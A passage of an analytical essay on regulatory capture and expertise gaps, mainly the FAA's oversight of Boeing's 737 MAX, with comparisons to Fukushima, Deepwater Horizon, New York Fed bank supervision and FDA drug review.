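The panel also believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to control pitch. If that is right, the FAA had people who could have understood MCAS, and the problem was mostly that they lacked information about it.

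But the information gap was only part of the problem. Nobody had assessed MCAS against the rule on how equipment suits the people who use it, and the FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in such questions. The unsupported reaction time was in the FAA's own guidance, so more information from Boeing would not have corrected it. The panel also had the advantage of knowing from the crashes which system to examine.

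### Deception and the criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but deferred prosecution under an agreement. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. The pilots had described MCAS as operating only in high-speed turns, and did not correct this after learning that it also operated at low speeds. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

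AP News' *Timeline* (2025) covers the years after the agreement. In 2022 a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case, and the judge dismissed the charge that November. Boeing's admission is therefore the main evidence of deception, and no criminal trial has confirmed it.

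The conduct Boeing admitted meets the standard for deception, since the pilots knew that their account was out of date. But the deception explains only part of what went wrong. The group they deceived decided on training, not on whether MCAS could rely on one sensor. According to the Justice Department's agreement, other Boeing employees had also told other FAA officials about MCAS's wider range. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the Joint Authorities panel had found Boeing "withheld key information". The panel's own wording is milder and mostly concerns scattered documents and poor communication.

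Better training might still have saved lives. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down on another flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots this procedure, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened anyway, so knowing the procedure did not reliably make up for the design.

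### The case for capture

The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and "the pernicious result of regulatory capture" in a report written after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Two senior Republicans on the committee had already said, in a statement printed by the transport trade publication AJOT, that the inspector general's timeline showed the FAA following its process. The inspector general and the Special Committee also found that the FAA had followed its process. These findings do not settle whether the FAA was captured, because an agency can follow a process that gives the firm too much influence.

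By the Carpenter and Moss test, the evidence for capture is mixed. The Joint Authorities panel thought that an informed FAA would probably have required design changes. That is a reasonable benchmark, and the actual decision was more favourable to Boeing. But if FAA engineers would have objected once they had the facts, the problem was missing information rather than a shift in their judgement towards Boeing's. The deception also counts against capture as an explanation for the training decision, since Boeing would not have needed to deceive officials already on its side.

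Other evidence suggests capture. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, House investigators found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Managers who side with the firm after their experts have explained a problem are much closer to being captured than officials who never knew about the problem. But these disputes concerned other equipment, so they are evidence about the FAA's relationship with Boeing, not about why it approved MCAS.

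The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash is harder to interpret. The agency now knew much more about MCAS, but it let the MAX keep flying for more than four months while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China and the European Union had already done so. A captured agency might have done this, but so might one that sincerely believed pilots would cope once they knew the procedure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests while deciding whether the MAX could fly again. If the finding is right, it is good evidence that Boeing deliberately tried to influence the verifier, but it concerns a later decision.

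The Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA were also verifiers, but they depended on Boeing for their jobs. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure their independence, and the Joint Authorities panel found signs of undue pressure on those working on the MAX. But according to the inspector general's earlier timeline, as Insurance Journal reported it, none of the pressure problems identified in the years it covered related directly to the MAX. The panel's findings and the timeline conflict, and neither shows that pressure led anyone to approve MCAS.

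### Laws, staffing and communication

Another explanation is pressure from Congress, which had supported delegation for decades. The laws in force when the FAA approved the MAX allowed delegation but did not oblige the FAA to delegate any particular finding. The law in which Congress told the FAA to work towards "full utilization" of delegation came into force in October 2018, more than a year and a half after the approval. The earlier laws may still have affected how many specialists the FAA hired, and how natural it seemed to hand work over.

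The FAA's thin staffing explains more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, compared with about 1,500 in Boeing's ODA unit. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the office supervised the unit's work rather than repeating it. But only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they had to make findings on the items the FAA kept while also auditing Boeing. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience. The panel thought the shortage might have kept specialists from getting involved in the MAX. It also noticed inconsistencies and typing errors in some of the formal papers, possibly a sign of haste.

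More staff would have helped only if they had known that MCAS deserved attention. Boeing did not present it as new, because an earlier version was already in use on a military tanker based on the 767. The Special Committee likewise calls MCAS an extension of a system with 200 million flight hours. The Joint Authorities panel thought the MAX's version differed enough from the tanker's that Boeing should have highlighted it as novel. Boeing's managers may not have understood the change well either, since House investigators concluded that the MAX's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

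Poor communication may be the simplest explanation for why nobody at the FAA worked out what the wider range meant for safety. The flight-test staff knew about the range, but assessing its effect on safety was the certification engineers' job. Better communication between them would not have required a new law or more independence from Boeing. It might not have been enough, though, because the inspector general's findings suggest that the FAA as a whole lacked a complete understanding of Boeing's safety assessments.

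All these failings probably contributed. The evidence is strongest for an information gap, caused by scattered documents, a design change late in the programme, deception of the training group, and a lack of communication between offices. Staff shortages and delegation made it less likely that anyone would notice the gap. The House committee's charge of capture is a plausible description of the wider relationship, but the record on MCAS does not establish it.

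### The defence of delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the FAA stays involved and supervises the work properly. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, including those of Canada and Europe. The panel objected that, on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently.

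Supporters of delegation can also point to a strong safety record. The panel put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The Special Committee reports that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The FAA used designees throughout that period. The committee warned that dismantling the system could endanger these gains because the FAA would lose expertise it could not easily replace.

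This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation, but weaker evidence that delegation makes it safe, since pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and better technology all contributed. The American figures also leave out the 346 people who died on the two MAX flights, because both airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

The record provides even less evidence about ODA, under which the company appoints and oversees its own reviewers. Boeing adopted ODA only in 2009, and many of the aircraft flying safely since then have older designs that the FAA approved under earlier forms of delegation. The 787 and the MAX were among the first Boeing aircraft certified under ODA. The FAA approved the flawed test plan for the 787's battery in 2007, before Boeing adopted ODA, so the battery failures aren't evidence against it. The MAX is, but one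 aircraft isn't enough to show whether ODA is worse than what it replaced.

The FAA has since shown that it can delegate less of this work. In August 2026 it approved the MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The approval took almost a decade, but the delay had several causes, so its length does not show how much time less delegation would add.

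## Surveys of Boeing's delegates and FAA engineers, and the reforms since 2020

Investigators of the 737 MAX disagreed about how much pressure Boeing had put on its delegates, the employees who make findings for the FAA. Boeing had surveyed the delegates about this in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 delegates took part. Of those who answered, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen leading the investigation, wrote to colleagues that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

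It isn't clear how many delegates Boeing invited to take the survey, but later counts put its unit at about 1,500. If the unit was that size at the time and everyone in it received the survey, about a third replied. The true share under pressure could then be anywhere from 14% to 79%, depending on the people who didn't reply, though neither extreme is likely. Delegates with a complaint may have been more likely to answer, but those who feared the consequences may not have replied.

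Bloomberg reported that the survey covered people working on several airliners, so it doesn't show how much pressure there was on the MAX. "Undue pressure" was also a broad category. Delegates' comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the company's technical expert and the FAA's representative. Overwork can spoil an inspection, but it is a staffing problem unless managers use it to get the finding they want. The double role is more worrying, and it isn't unique to Boeing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer, described having to prepare engines for tests that he also conducted on the FAA's behalf.

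Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee in October 2019 that 97% of the employees surveyed knew how to report undue pressure, but this does not address the 29% who feared the consequences of reporting it. According to the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives, Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat delegates, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's follow-up and agreed with it. But Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA had already sent Boeing a letter of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019, and that it sent another in March 2020. Such a letter opens an inquiry without establishing wrongdoing.

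### What FAA staff thought of their managers

Bloomberg's *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020) reports that in a 2019 survey of the FAA's own employees, only 39% of respondents thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on the agency's safety decisions. Front-line specialists also feared that industry's concerns came first and that senior managers did not have to answer for decisions that favoured business. The FAA sent a summary to Congress in August 2020. DeFazio and Larsen called the results "damning" in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on Results of 2019 FAA Employee Survey* (2020).

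Some of the other 61% may have had no opinion on whether industry was too powerful. The FAA also ran the survey after two crashes, when its staff had good reason to be critical. But FAA engineers are well placed to notice capture, because they see both the technical advice and what managers do with it.

One dispute between engineers and managers concerned the Boeing 787 battery. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff that a colleague had warned FAA managers about the lack of a fireproof enclosure around the battery. The colleague thought an uncontrolled fire could cause a catastrophic failure. After the batteries failed in 2013, the FAA required a steel box vented to the outside, which Collins said the colleague had originally proposed.

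If Collins is right, an expertise gap explains less of the 787 case than the NTSB's account suggests. An engineer could see the value of a steel box around the battery without knowing how a short circuit spreads from cell to cell. Boeing and the FAA may still have made an honest error about the nail test, but the FAA's own specialist had warned its managers about the risk of fire. The managers may have sided with Boeing or believed its estimate that battery failures would be extremely rare. Collins was describing someone else's warning years later, so his account is suggestive rather than conclusive.

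In *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, FAA engineer Mike Dostert alleged more broadly that managers "routinely overrule technical specialists" and that senior executives' bonuses depend partly on meeting industry's schedules and needs. He attributed the claim about bonuses to an unnamed "reliable source". It may be more useful than another opinion survey because somebody with access to the executives' performance agreements could check it.

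Surveys and whistleblowers can establish that people felt pressure or disagreed with their managers, but they are much worse at showing whether anyone approved something unsafe as a result. A delegate who gave in to pressure and one who resisted it could both truthfully report it. Cultural capture might not show up at all, because delegates who have adopted the company's outlook don't feel pressured. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments greatly underestimated their own bias. The high figure at Boeing therefore does not prove capture, and a low one would not have ruled it out. Better evidence would come from checking whether delegates who reported pressure had approved more items that later needed correction.

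If many delegates are afraid to complain, a small number of official complaints is weak evidence that there is little pressure.

### Staffing, skills and pay

In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing delegates, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. That is one for every 60 delegates. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had counted 24 engineers in 2019. The two counts use slightly different categories, but the office appears to have barely grown since the crashes.

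It is less clear why the office was so small. Dostert says that FAA managers intended this. In his account, a senior official thought the Seattle engineers were too conservative, and managers set up a separate Boeing office to keep them from holding up certification. It had fewer than 45 employees, in an agency of more than 44,000. A manager in the Boeing office told the inspector general that the FAA had delegated MCAS because of limited resources and a tight schedule. If Dostert is right about the office's origin, managers' sympathy for industry caused the shortage, and a staffing explanation would not rule out capture.

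Daniel Elwell, a former acting head of the FAA, had testified that taking over the delegates' work would require 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion. Dostert replied that the FAA had overseen the Boeing 757, 767, 777 and 747-400 with fewer people in Seattle than it had after the MAX crashes. His comparison doesn't quite address Elwell's estimate, because the FAA also used delegates on those older aircraft. But at that time FAA engineers assessed each candidate's competence and ethics and could talk to delegates directly. Returning to that arrangement would presumably cost far less than replacing the delegates.

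Talking with delegates is one of the easier ways for a regulator to narrow an expertise gap, but a shortage of staff can prevent it. Dostert says Boeing required its delegates to get permission before contacting the FAA. At General Electric, the obstacle came from the FAA, whose local managers reportedly asked delegates not to call because nobody in the office was free to answer their questions.

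The evidence on pay is mostly indirect. An expert panel that reported in 2024 heard that experienced delegates were leaving Boeing and that efforts to keep them, including incentive pay, were failing. It heard of a similar problem among the FAA staff who oversaw them, and recommended that the agency start or improve retention schemes. Engineers also consider things other than pay. Dostert reports that when Boeing moved well-paid jobs out of Washington state, several experienced engineers joined the FAA rather than relocate.

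Boeing also lost expertise. The panel said the company's specialists in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, set the "gold standard" during development of the 757 and 767. Reorganisation, downsizing and relocation later weakened that expertise, and Boeing was trying to rebuild it. A firm and its verifier can therefore both lose expertise while the gap between them stays the same.

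### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions correspond to weaknesses that the MAX investigations had found. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff reviewed the FAA's progress a year later.

| What the Act required | Weakness it addressed | Position in late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA approval of each delegate, and FAA advisers to supervise delegates directly | Boeing chose the delegates and stood between them and the FAA | In force, but the committee's staff were still urging the FAA to strengthen supervision |
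| No delegation of safety-critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how people will respond | The FAA had relied on untested reaction times | In force, but the committee's staff wanted immediate interim measures |
| A review of the FAA's technical workforce | Too few staff and missing specialist skills | The FAA had missed the September deadline |
| A rule requiring manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks | Weak checks inside the company | The FAA had begun work but had not yet proposed a rule |
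| A yearly survey of the FAA's safety culture | Staff doubts about managers' priorities | The FAA had not yet carried out the survey |

The Act also gave whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, which may help people like the 29% in Boeing's survey.

The first two provisions matter most for delegation. Approving delegates individually restores some of the FAA's knowledge about people, which Downer thought a regulator of advanced technology needs. The rule on human factors requires the FAA to examine an assumption before delegating work that depends on it. But neither provision guarantees that the FAA has staff who can make these assessments, so missing the deadline for the workforce review was a substantive failure. Boeing also still paid the delegates, and the Gujarat audit experiment suggests that who pays a verifier can matter a great deal.

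### The 2024 expert panel

The Act also called for an expert review of companies with delegated authority over large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA selected the panel, which first met in March 2023. Its members included two NASA specialists and several FAA employees, one of whom managed an office that oversaw Boeing. The panel published its conclusions in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

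Panel members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had carried out, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. This was much better access than most outsiders get, but members had to sign non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from using assistants to go through the material and from publishing anything proprietary. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The findings often give "some" or "many" where numbers would be more informative.

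In 2021, Boeing moved the administration of its delegates away from its design engineers and business units. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Some delegates said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments. Others had hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms worked, received none, and concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms.

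The most troubling finding for the question of capture is that FAA staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers had reached agreements that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own delegates, without consulting either. In those cases, Boeing's employees had apparently been stricter than senior FAA officials. The panel did not say how many such cases it had heard about or what they concerned, and the managers may sometimes have been right. But the finding is consistent with Dostert's account and with the House investigators' claim that the FAA had overruled its experts, and it draws on several more years of experience with the system.

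FAA staff also relied on delegates in ways the rules were not designed for, asking them about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. The panel objected that this put delegates in a difficult position. The practice also suggests that the FAA lacked good sources of its own.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The acceptance is only weak evidence against capture, because although a captured agency might have looked for reasons to reject some of the criticism, accepting a recommendation is easy until someone checks that it has been carried out.

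The panel had advised Boeing to make more use of its unions' knowledge. In April 2024, Plunkett and Anderson (2024) complained in *Status report*, a memo for the union that represents Boeing's engineers, that the company had not engaged with the union in any meaningful way despite several attempts. The union had an interest in a larger role, and the memo came less than two months after the panel reported.

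### The door plug accident

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because the agency had not made Boeing correct repeated failures in recording and controlling the removal of parts.

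The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX from Boeing's delegates in 2019, and the FAA (2020) said that its own staff would review each newly built MAX in person. Alaska Airlines received the aircraft about two months before the accident, so Boeing's delegates had not signed its certificate. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes Boeing's loss of certificate authority to the door plug accident, but by the FAA's dates Boeing had lost it years earlier.

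An independent verifier therefore checked the aircraft and missed the fault, probably because the finished cabin wall hides the bolts. An inspector at the end of the production line, whoever pays them, cannot see much of what happened earlier. Somebody had to notice during production that workers were opening the panel without properly recording it. That takes access and time in the factory more than advanced engineering knowledge, so this was mainly an information gap.

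The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, and raised the limit in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). It also sought $3.1 million in fines for a series of alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The fines were trivial next to the more than $20 billion that the MAX crashes and grounding had cost Boeing. The production limit was a serious penalty because it restricted how many aircraft Boeing could sell. The FAA kept it in place for so long that it is evidence against the idea that Boeing controlled the agency's oversight of its factories, though it doesn't show whether Boeing controlled design approval.

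### Alternate weeks

In 2022 the FAA also took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787, because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time on the production process.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both types from 20 July. The FAA (2026) explained that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

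This was a useful comparison of a firm's employees with a government regulator because both worked to the same standard, like the state and federal bank examiners who take turns at the same banks. Aircraft built in one week should also be much like those built in the next, provided Boeing did not schedule the difficult ones for particular weeks. If the delegates had been approving aircraft with faults that FAA inspectors routinely caught, the two sets of findings would probably have differed. The result is some evidence that the delegates were not noticeably lax about common faults.

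The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the FAA's announcement gives no counts and does not define "comparable". It is also unclear who recorded the findings. If Boeing and the FAA each recorded them in the weeks when they issued the certificates, similar numbers suggest that the two were similarly strict. If FAA inspectors recorded them every week, similar numbers show only that the aircraft were of similar quality.

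The main difficulty is that serious faults are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that FAA inspectors and Boeing's delegates each check 200 aircraft, and that one aircraft in a hundred has a serious fault. The inspectors catch every such fault, and the delegates catch only half. On average, the inspectors would find two faults and the delegates one. But about two times in five, the delegates would by chance find at least as many as the inspectors. A comparison of this size could easily miss a large difference in how well the two groups catch the faults that matter most.

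The delegates also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors and that Boeing wanted its authority back. Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when they knew that someone would repeat some of their measurements, and Boeing's delegates may have been unusually careful for the same reason. If so, their results would not show how they will behave after the comparison ends. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. It could also check whether the standard has held by occasionally returning to alternate weeks without much notice.

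Even perfect agreement between Boeing and the FAA would not show that their findings were right. Both missed the flaw in the 787's safety assessment, and the alternate weeks would not have exposed a fault like the missing bolts if neither side could see it. The FAA's reasoning on this point is sensible. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors would now spend more time looking for risks earlier in manufacturing, which is where the door plug error happened.

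The comparison is least informative about new designs. Much of the work of issuing an airworthiness certificate consists of checking a finished aircraft against approved drawings and records. An experienced FAA inspector can probably do this about as well as a Boeing employee, so the firm has little advantage in expertise to exploit. But judging a new flight-control system requires deciding whether the assumptions behind it are sound, which can't be checked against an approved drawing. If Boeing's engineers and the FAA's agree about such a system, the FAA may have reached the same conclusion independently, or it may have taken Boeing's word for it.

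The FAA also seems to treat the two jobs differently. It was more closely involved in judging the design of the MAX 7, which it approved a month after returning the certificates. To compare the two verifiers on a new design, the agency would need separate teams to assess the same system without seeing each other's conclusions. It might then have to wait years for the aircraft's service record to show which team was right.

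## Inquiries into nuclear power, drilling, bank supervision and drug review

Inquiries into nuclear power, offshore drilling and bank supervision have also found regulators who deferred to firms that knew more than they did. The problem therefore isn't unique to aviation, where the FAA delegates much of its work and a single company dominates American airliner manufacturing. Drug review in the United States may be an exception.

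### The Fukushima nuclear accident

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, the first in its history, which interviewed more than 1,000 people. In 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed regulatory capture. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later reviewed its findings and the reforms that followed (Kurokawa and Ninomiya 2018, in *Examining Regulatory Capture*).

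The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had information that its regulator lacked. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could strike the site, which was prepared for waves of about six metres. Managers doubted the figure and asked for more research. TEPCO gave the figure to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) only four days before the tsunami struck. But the commission found that NISA, like TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power.

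NISA knew still more about the danger from earthquakes. After Japan revised its earthquake guidance in 2006, NISA required operators to check existing plants against it. TEPCO's interim reports in 2009 showed that four of the Fukushima reactors had very limited protection. The final report was due that June, but TEPCO decided internally to postpone it until January 2016. According to Kurokawa and Ninomiya, NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcing but tacitly accepted the delay and left the work to TEPCO's discretion. TEPCO had not reinforced units 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck.

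The commission concluded that the regulators' lack of expertise had led to capture. NISA's staff rotated through the economy ministry every few years, so few of them became specialists. But the delayed reinforcement is a poor example of an expertise gap, because NISA knew without TEPCO's help that the work was necessary. It still let the company decide, as a captured verifier would. A lack of specialists may have made it harder for officials to insist that the work could be done sooner, but that is a guess.

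The evidence of intent is also better than in the 787 case. TEPCO opposed new requirements through the power companies' federation, fearing that they would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The commission, as quoted in GEPR (2012), also found that the companies had tried to steer radiation research towards finding smaller health risks. It is less certain that lobbying caused NISA's leniency. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the law gave it no authority to make old plants meet new standards, so it might have been lenient anyway.

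A shortage of staff explains little of NISA's failure. Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* separates three kinds of regulatory failure (lack of resources, poor management or expertise, and capture) and finds no evidence that the agency was short of resources. Kurokawa also blames a Japanese reluctance to dissent, but the GEPR commentary on the commission's report rejects cultural explanations because they would imply that nuclear plants in other countries were safe.

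Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with a new regulator, which can make old plants meet new standards. Critics disagree about whether it is too weak or too strict. Kurokawa and Ninomiya call the changes cosmetic, and a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency found that inspectors were not free to go where they wanted. The International House of Japan (2026) complains that the regulator sets one-sided demands and allows little dialogue with operators. Both criticisms could be right, because a regulator can demand a great deal of paperwork and still see too little of what happens inside a plant.

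### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The resulting explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the MMS had "a tendency to defer to industry" and too little technical expertise.

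The companies had information that the MMS did not. Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, had run laboratory tests in which similar cement proved unstable, but the MMS did not ask for such results. Its rules also neither required nor set a procedure for the test that the crew later used to check whether the well was sealed. In that test, the crew lowered the pressure in the well, saw signs that oil and gas were leaking in, and explained them away. The people closest to the equipment also misjudged it, as happened with the 787 battery.

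The MMS was also poorly equipped to interpret what it did see. In a survey for the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), almost half the inspectors who responded thought they had not received enough training. Some relied on company representatives to explain the technology they were inspecting. According to the commission's *Final Report* (2011), the MMS took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's request to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well. An agency with few specialists could hardly have examined the request properly in that time, though a specialist might have approved it just as quickly.

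The industry sometimes influenced regulation without changing the agency's judgement. Under several administrations, the MMS tried to require every company to adopt a documented system for managing safety, but the industry objected and the MMS did not impose the requirement until September 2010. The MMS also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the proposal after companies complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed with them. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The MMS staff who drafted these rules evidently did not share the industry's outlook. This is the kind of capture Stigler described, in which an industry gets what it wants through politics, and it widened the information gap between the MMS and the companies.

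A separate investigation by the Interior Department's inspector general found that some MMS inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil companies, including trips to football games. Because these gifts were another source of influence, the MMS is a weaker example than the FAA of how expertise alone can sway a verifier.

Much of the expertise the MMS lacked existed elsewhere. Snow reports in *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill* that the government brought in experts from industry and other agencies once the limits of the agency's scientific knowledge became apparent. The Department of Energy's laboratories helped diagnose the failed blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency. The commission asked Chevron, which had no part in the well, to test the cement. A rival company can sometimes provide expertise a regulator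 lacks, although it may be reluctant to criticise practices it also uses.

The commission proposed an independent safety agency with its own ability to assess complicated risks. It also wanted companies drilling in the most dangerous areas to submit a "safety case", a structured, documented argument that their plans for managing risk are adequate. The company has to make the case, but agency staff still have to judge whether it is sound. Senator John Barrasso objected that the commission's own members "weren't experts on oil drilling in the Gulf", according to Hart Energy's *Oil Spill Commission Under Attack*. That is a fair concern about any outside reviewer, though the Chevron tests show how the commission could obtain expertise it lacked.

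The government later gave leasing and safety to separate agencies. But the new safety regulator also planned to keep some inspectors close to the industry, stationing them around the clock on two rigs that Shell would use off Alaska (World Oil, 2012). Bank supervisors had already tried a similar arrangement.

### Examiners inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the largest American banks through examiners who had offices inside those banks. A bank knows its trading positions and risk models far better than any outsider. Examiners on the premises can attend meetings, ask follow-up questions and learn which staff to believe, but they also spend their days among the people they have to criticise.

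In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim reported that many had been reluctant to press banks to change. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to get information and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" would help. An examiner who antagonised a bank might learn less from it, so deferring to the bank could seem like part of good supervision.

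One supervisor told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). The remark describes something close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture" from the report, as ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) also notes, but Beim refused.

Beim's interviews do not show that the banks caused all of this deference. Some interviewees blamed a lack of seniority and training, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Others described a fear of contradicting superiors and layers of internal review in which managers weakened findings. An agency with these habits would probably be timid even with a firm that had no interest in influencing it. The report also relies on staff's memories and beliefs and has no independent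 measure of how strict they should have been.

In 2009 a team of experts from across the Federal Reserve System, who had no daily ties to JPMorgan Chase, recommended a full examination of the bank's unit that later lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. The New York Fed never carried it out, according to a report by the Fed's inspector general that National Review quotes. The inspector general attributed this partly to competing priorities and staff turnover, so deference to the bank may not have been the reason.

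The argument resumed in 2014, when the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts from about 46 hours of secret recordings. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed had hired to examine Goldman Sachs, made the recordings before the Fed dismissed her in 2012, after seven months. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said that superiors had pressed her to change this finding. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady", but his team raised the matter only mildly at a meeting with the bank.

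The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance, not for raising concerns about a bank. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was only advisory, so no court decided whose account was right.

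The recordings are good evidence of how supervisors spoke to each other and to the bank. They are much weaker evidence that the New York Fed reached the wrong conclusion about Goldman, because a supervisor might reasonably think that the bank had a policy, even if it was imperfect. If Segarra was right, however, the problem was not a lack of knowledge, because she had found the weakness while working on site and explained it, but her superiors would not accept it.

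The Federal Reserve now has a committee that coordinates supervision of the largest banks from Washington, so examiners inside a bank can gather information without having the final say on how to respond. Moving examiners out of the banks would reduce the social pressure on them, but they would learn less about the banks. American regulators dropped a plan to do so during Donald Trump's first term. Letting evaluators work inside AI companies creates a similar trade-off between information and social pressure.

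Beim's findings do not show that examiners working from their own offices would have been tougher. They might have been just as deferential and less well informed. A fair comparison would need on-site and off-site examiners to review the same bank.

### The Food and Drug Administration

A company seeking approval for a new medicine also knows far more about it than anyone else at the start. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has unusual ways to learn what the company knows. It employs its own physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists. A 1962 law requires a company to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that its drug works. The FDA can block a trial before it starts, comment on its design, and inspect the hospitals where it takes place. Its statisticians usually receive data on individual patients, so they can repeat the company's analysis or try a different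 one.

These powers address two ways an expertise gap can distort a verifier's judgement. A company has less room to select favourable evidence when the FDA knows which trials the company has run and has discussed in advance what they should measure. The FDA also does not have to accept the company's interpretation of results it can analyse itself. It can consult university researchers who understand the disease and may have tested similar drugs. The FAA had no comparable research community to consult on MCAS, which Boeing had designed for its own aircraft.

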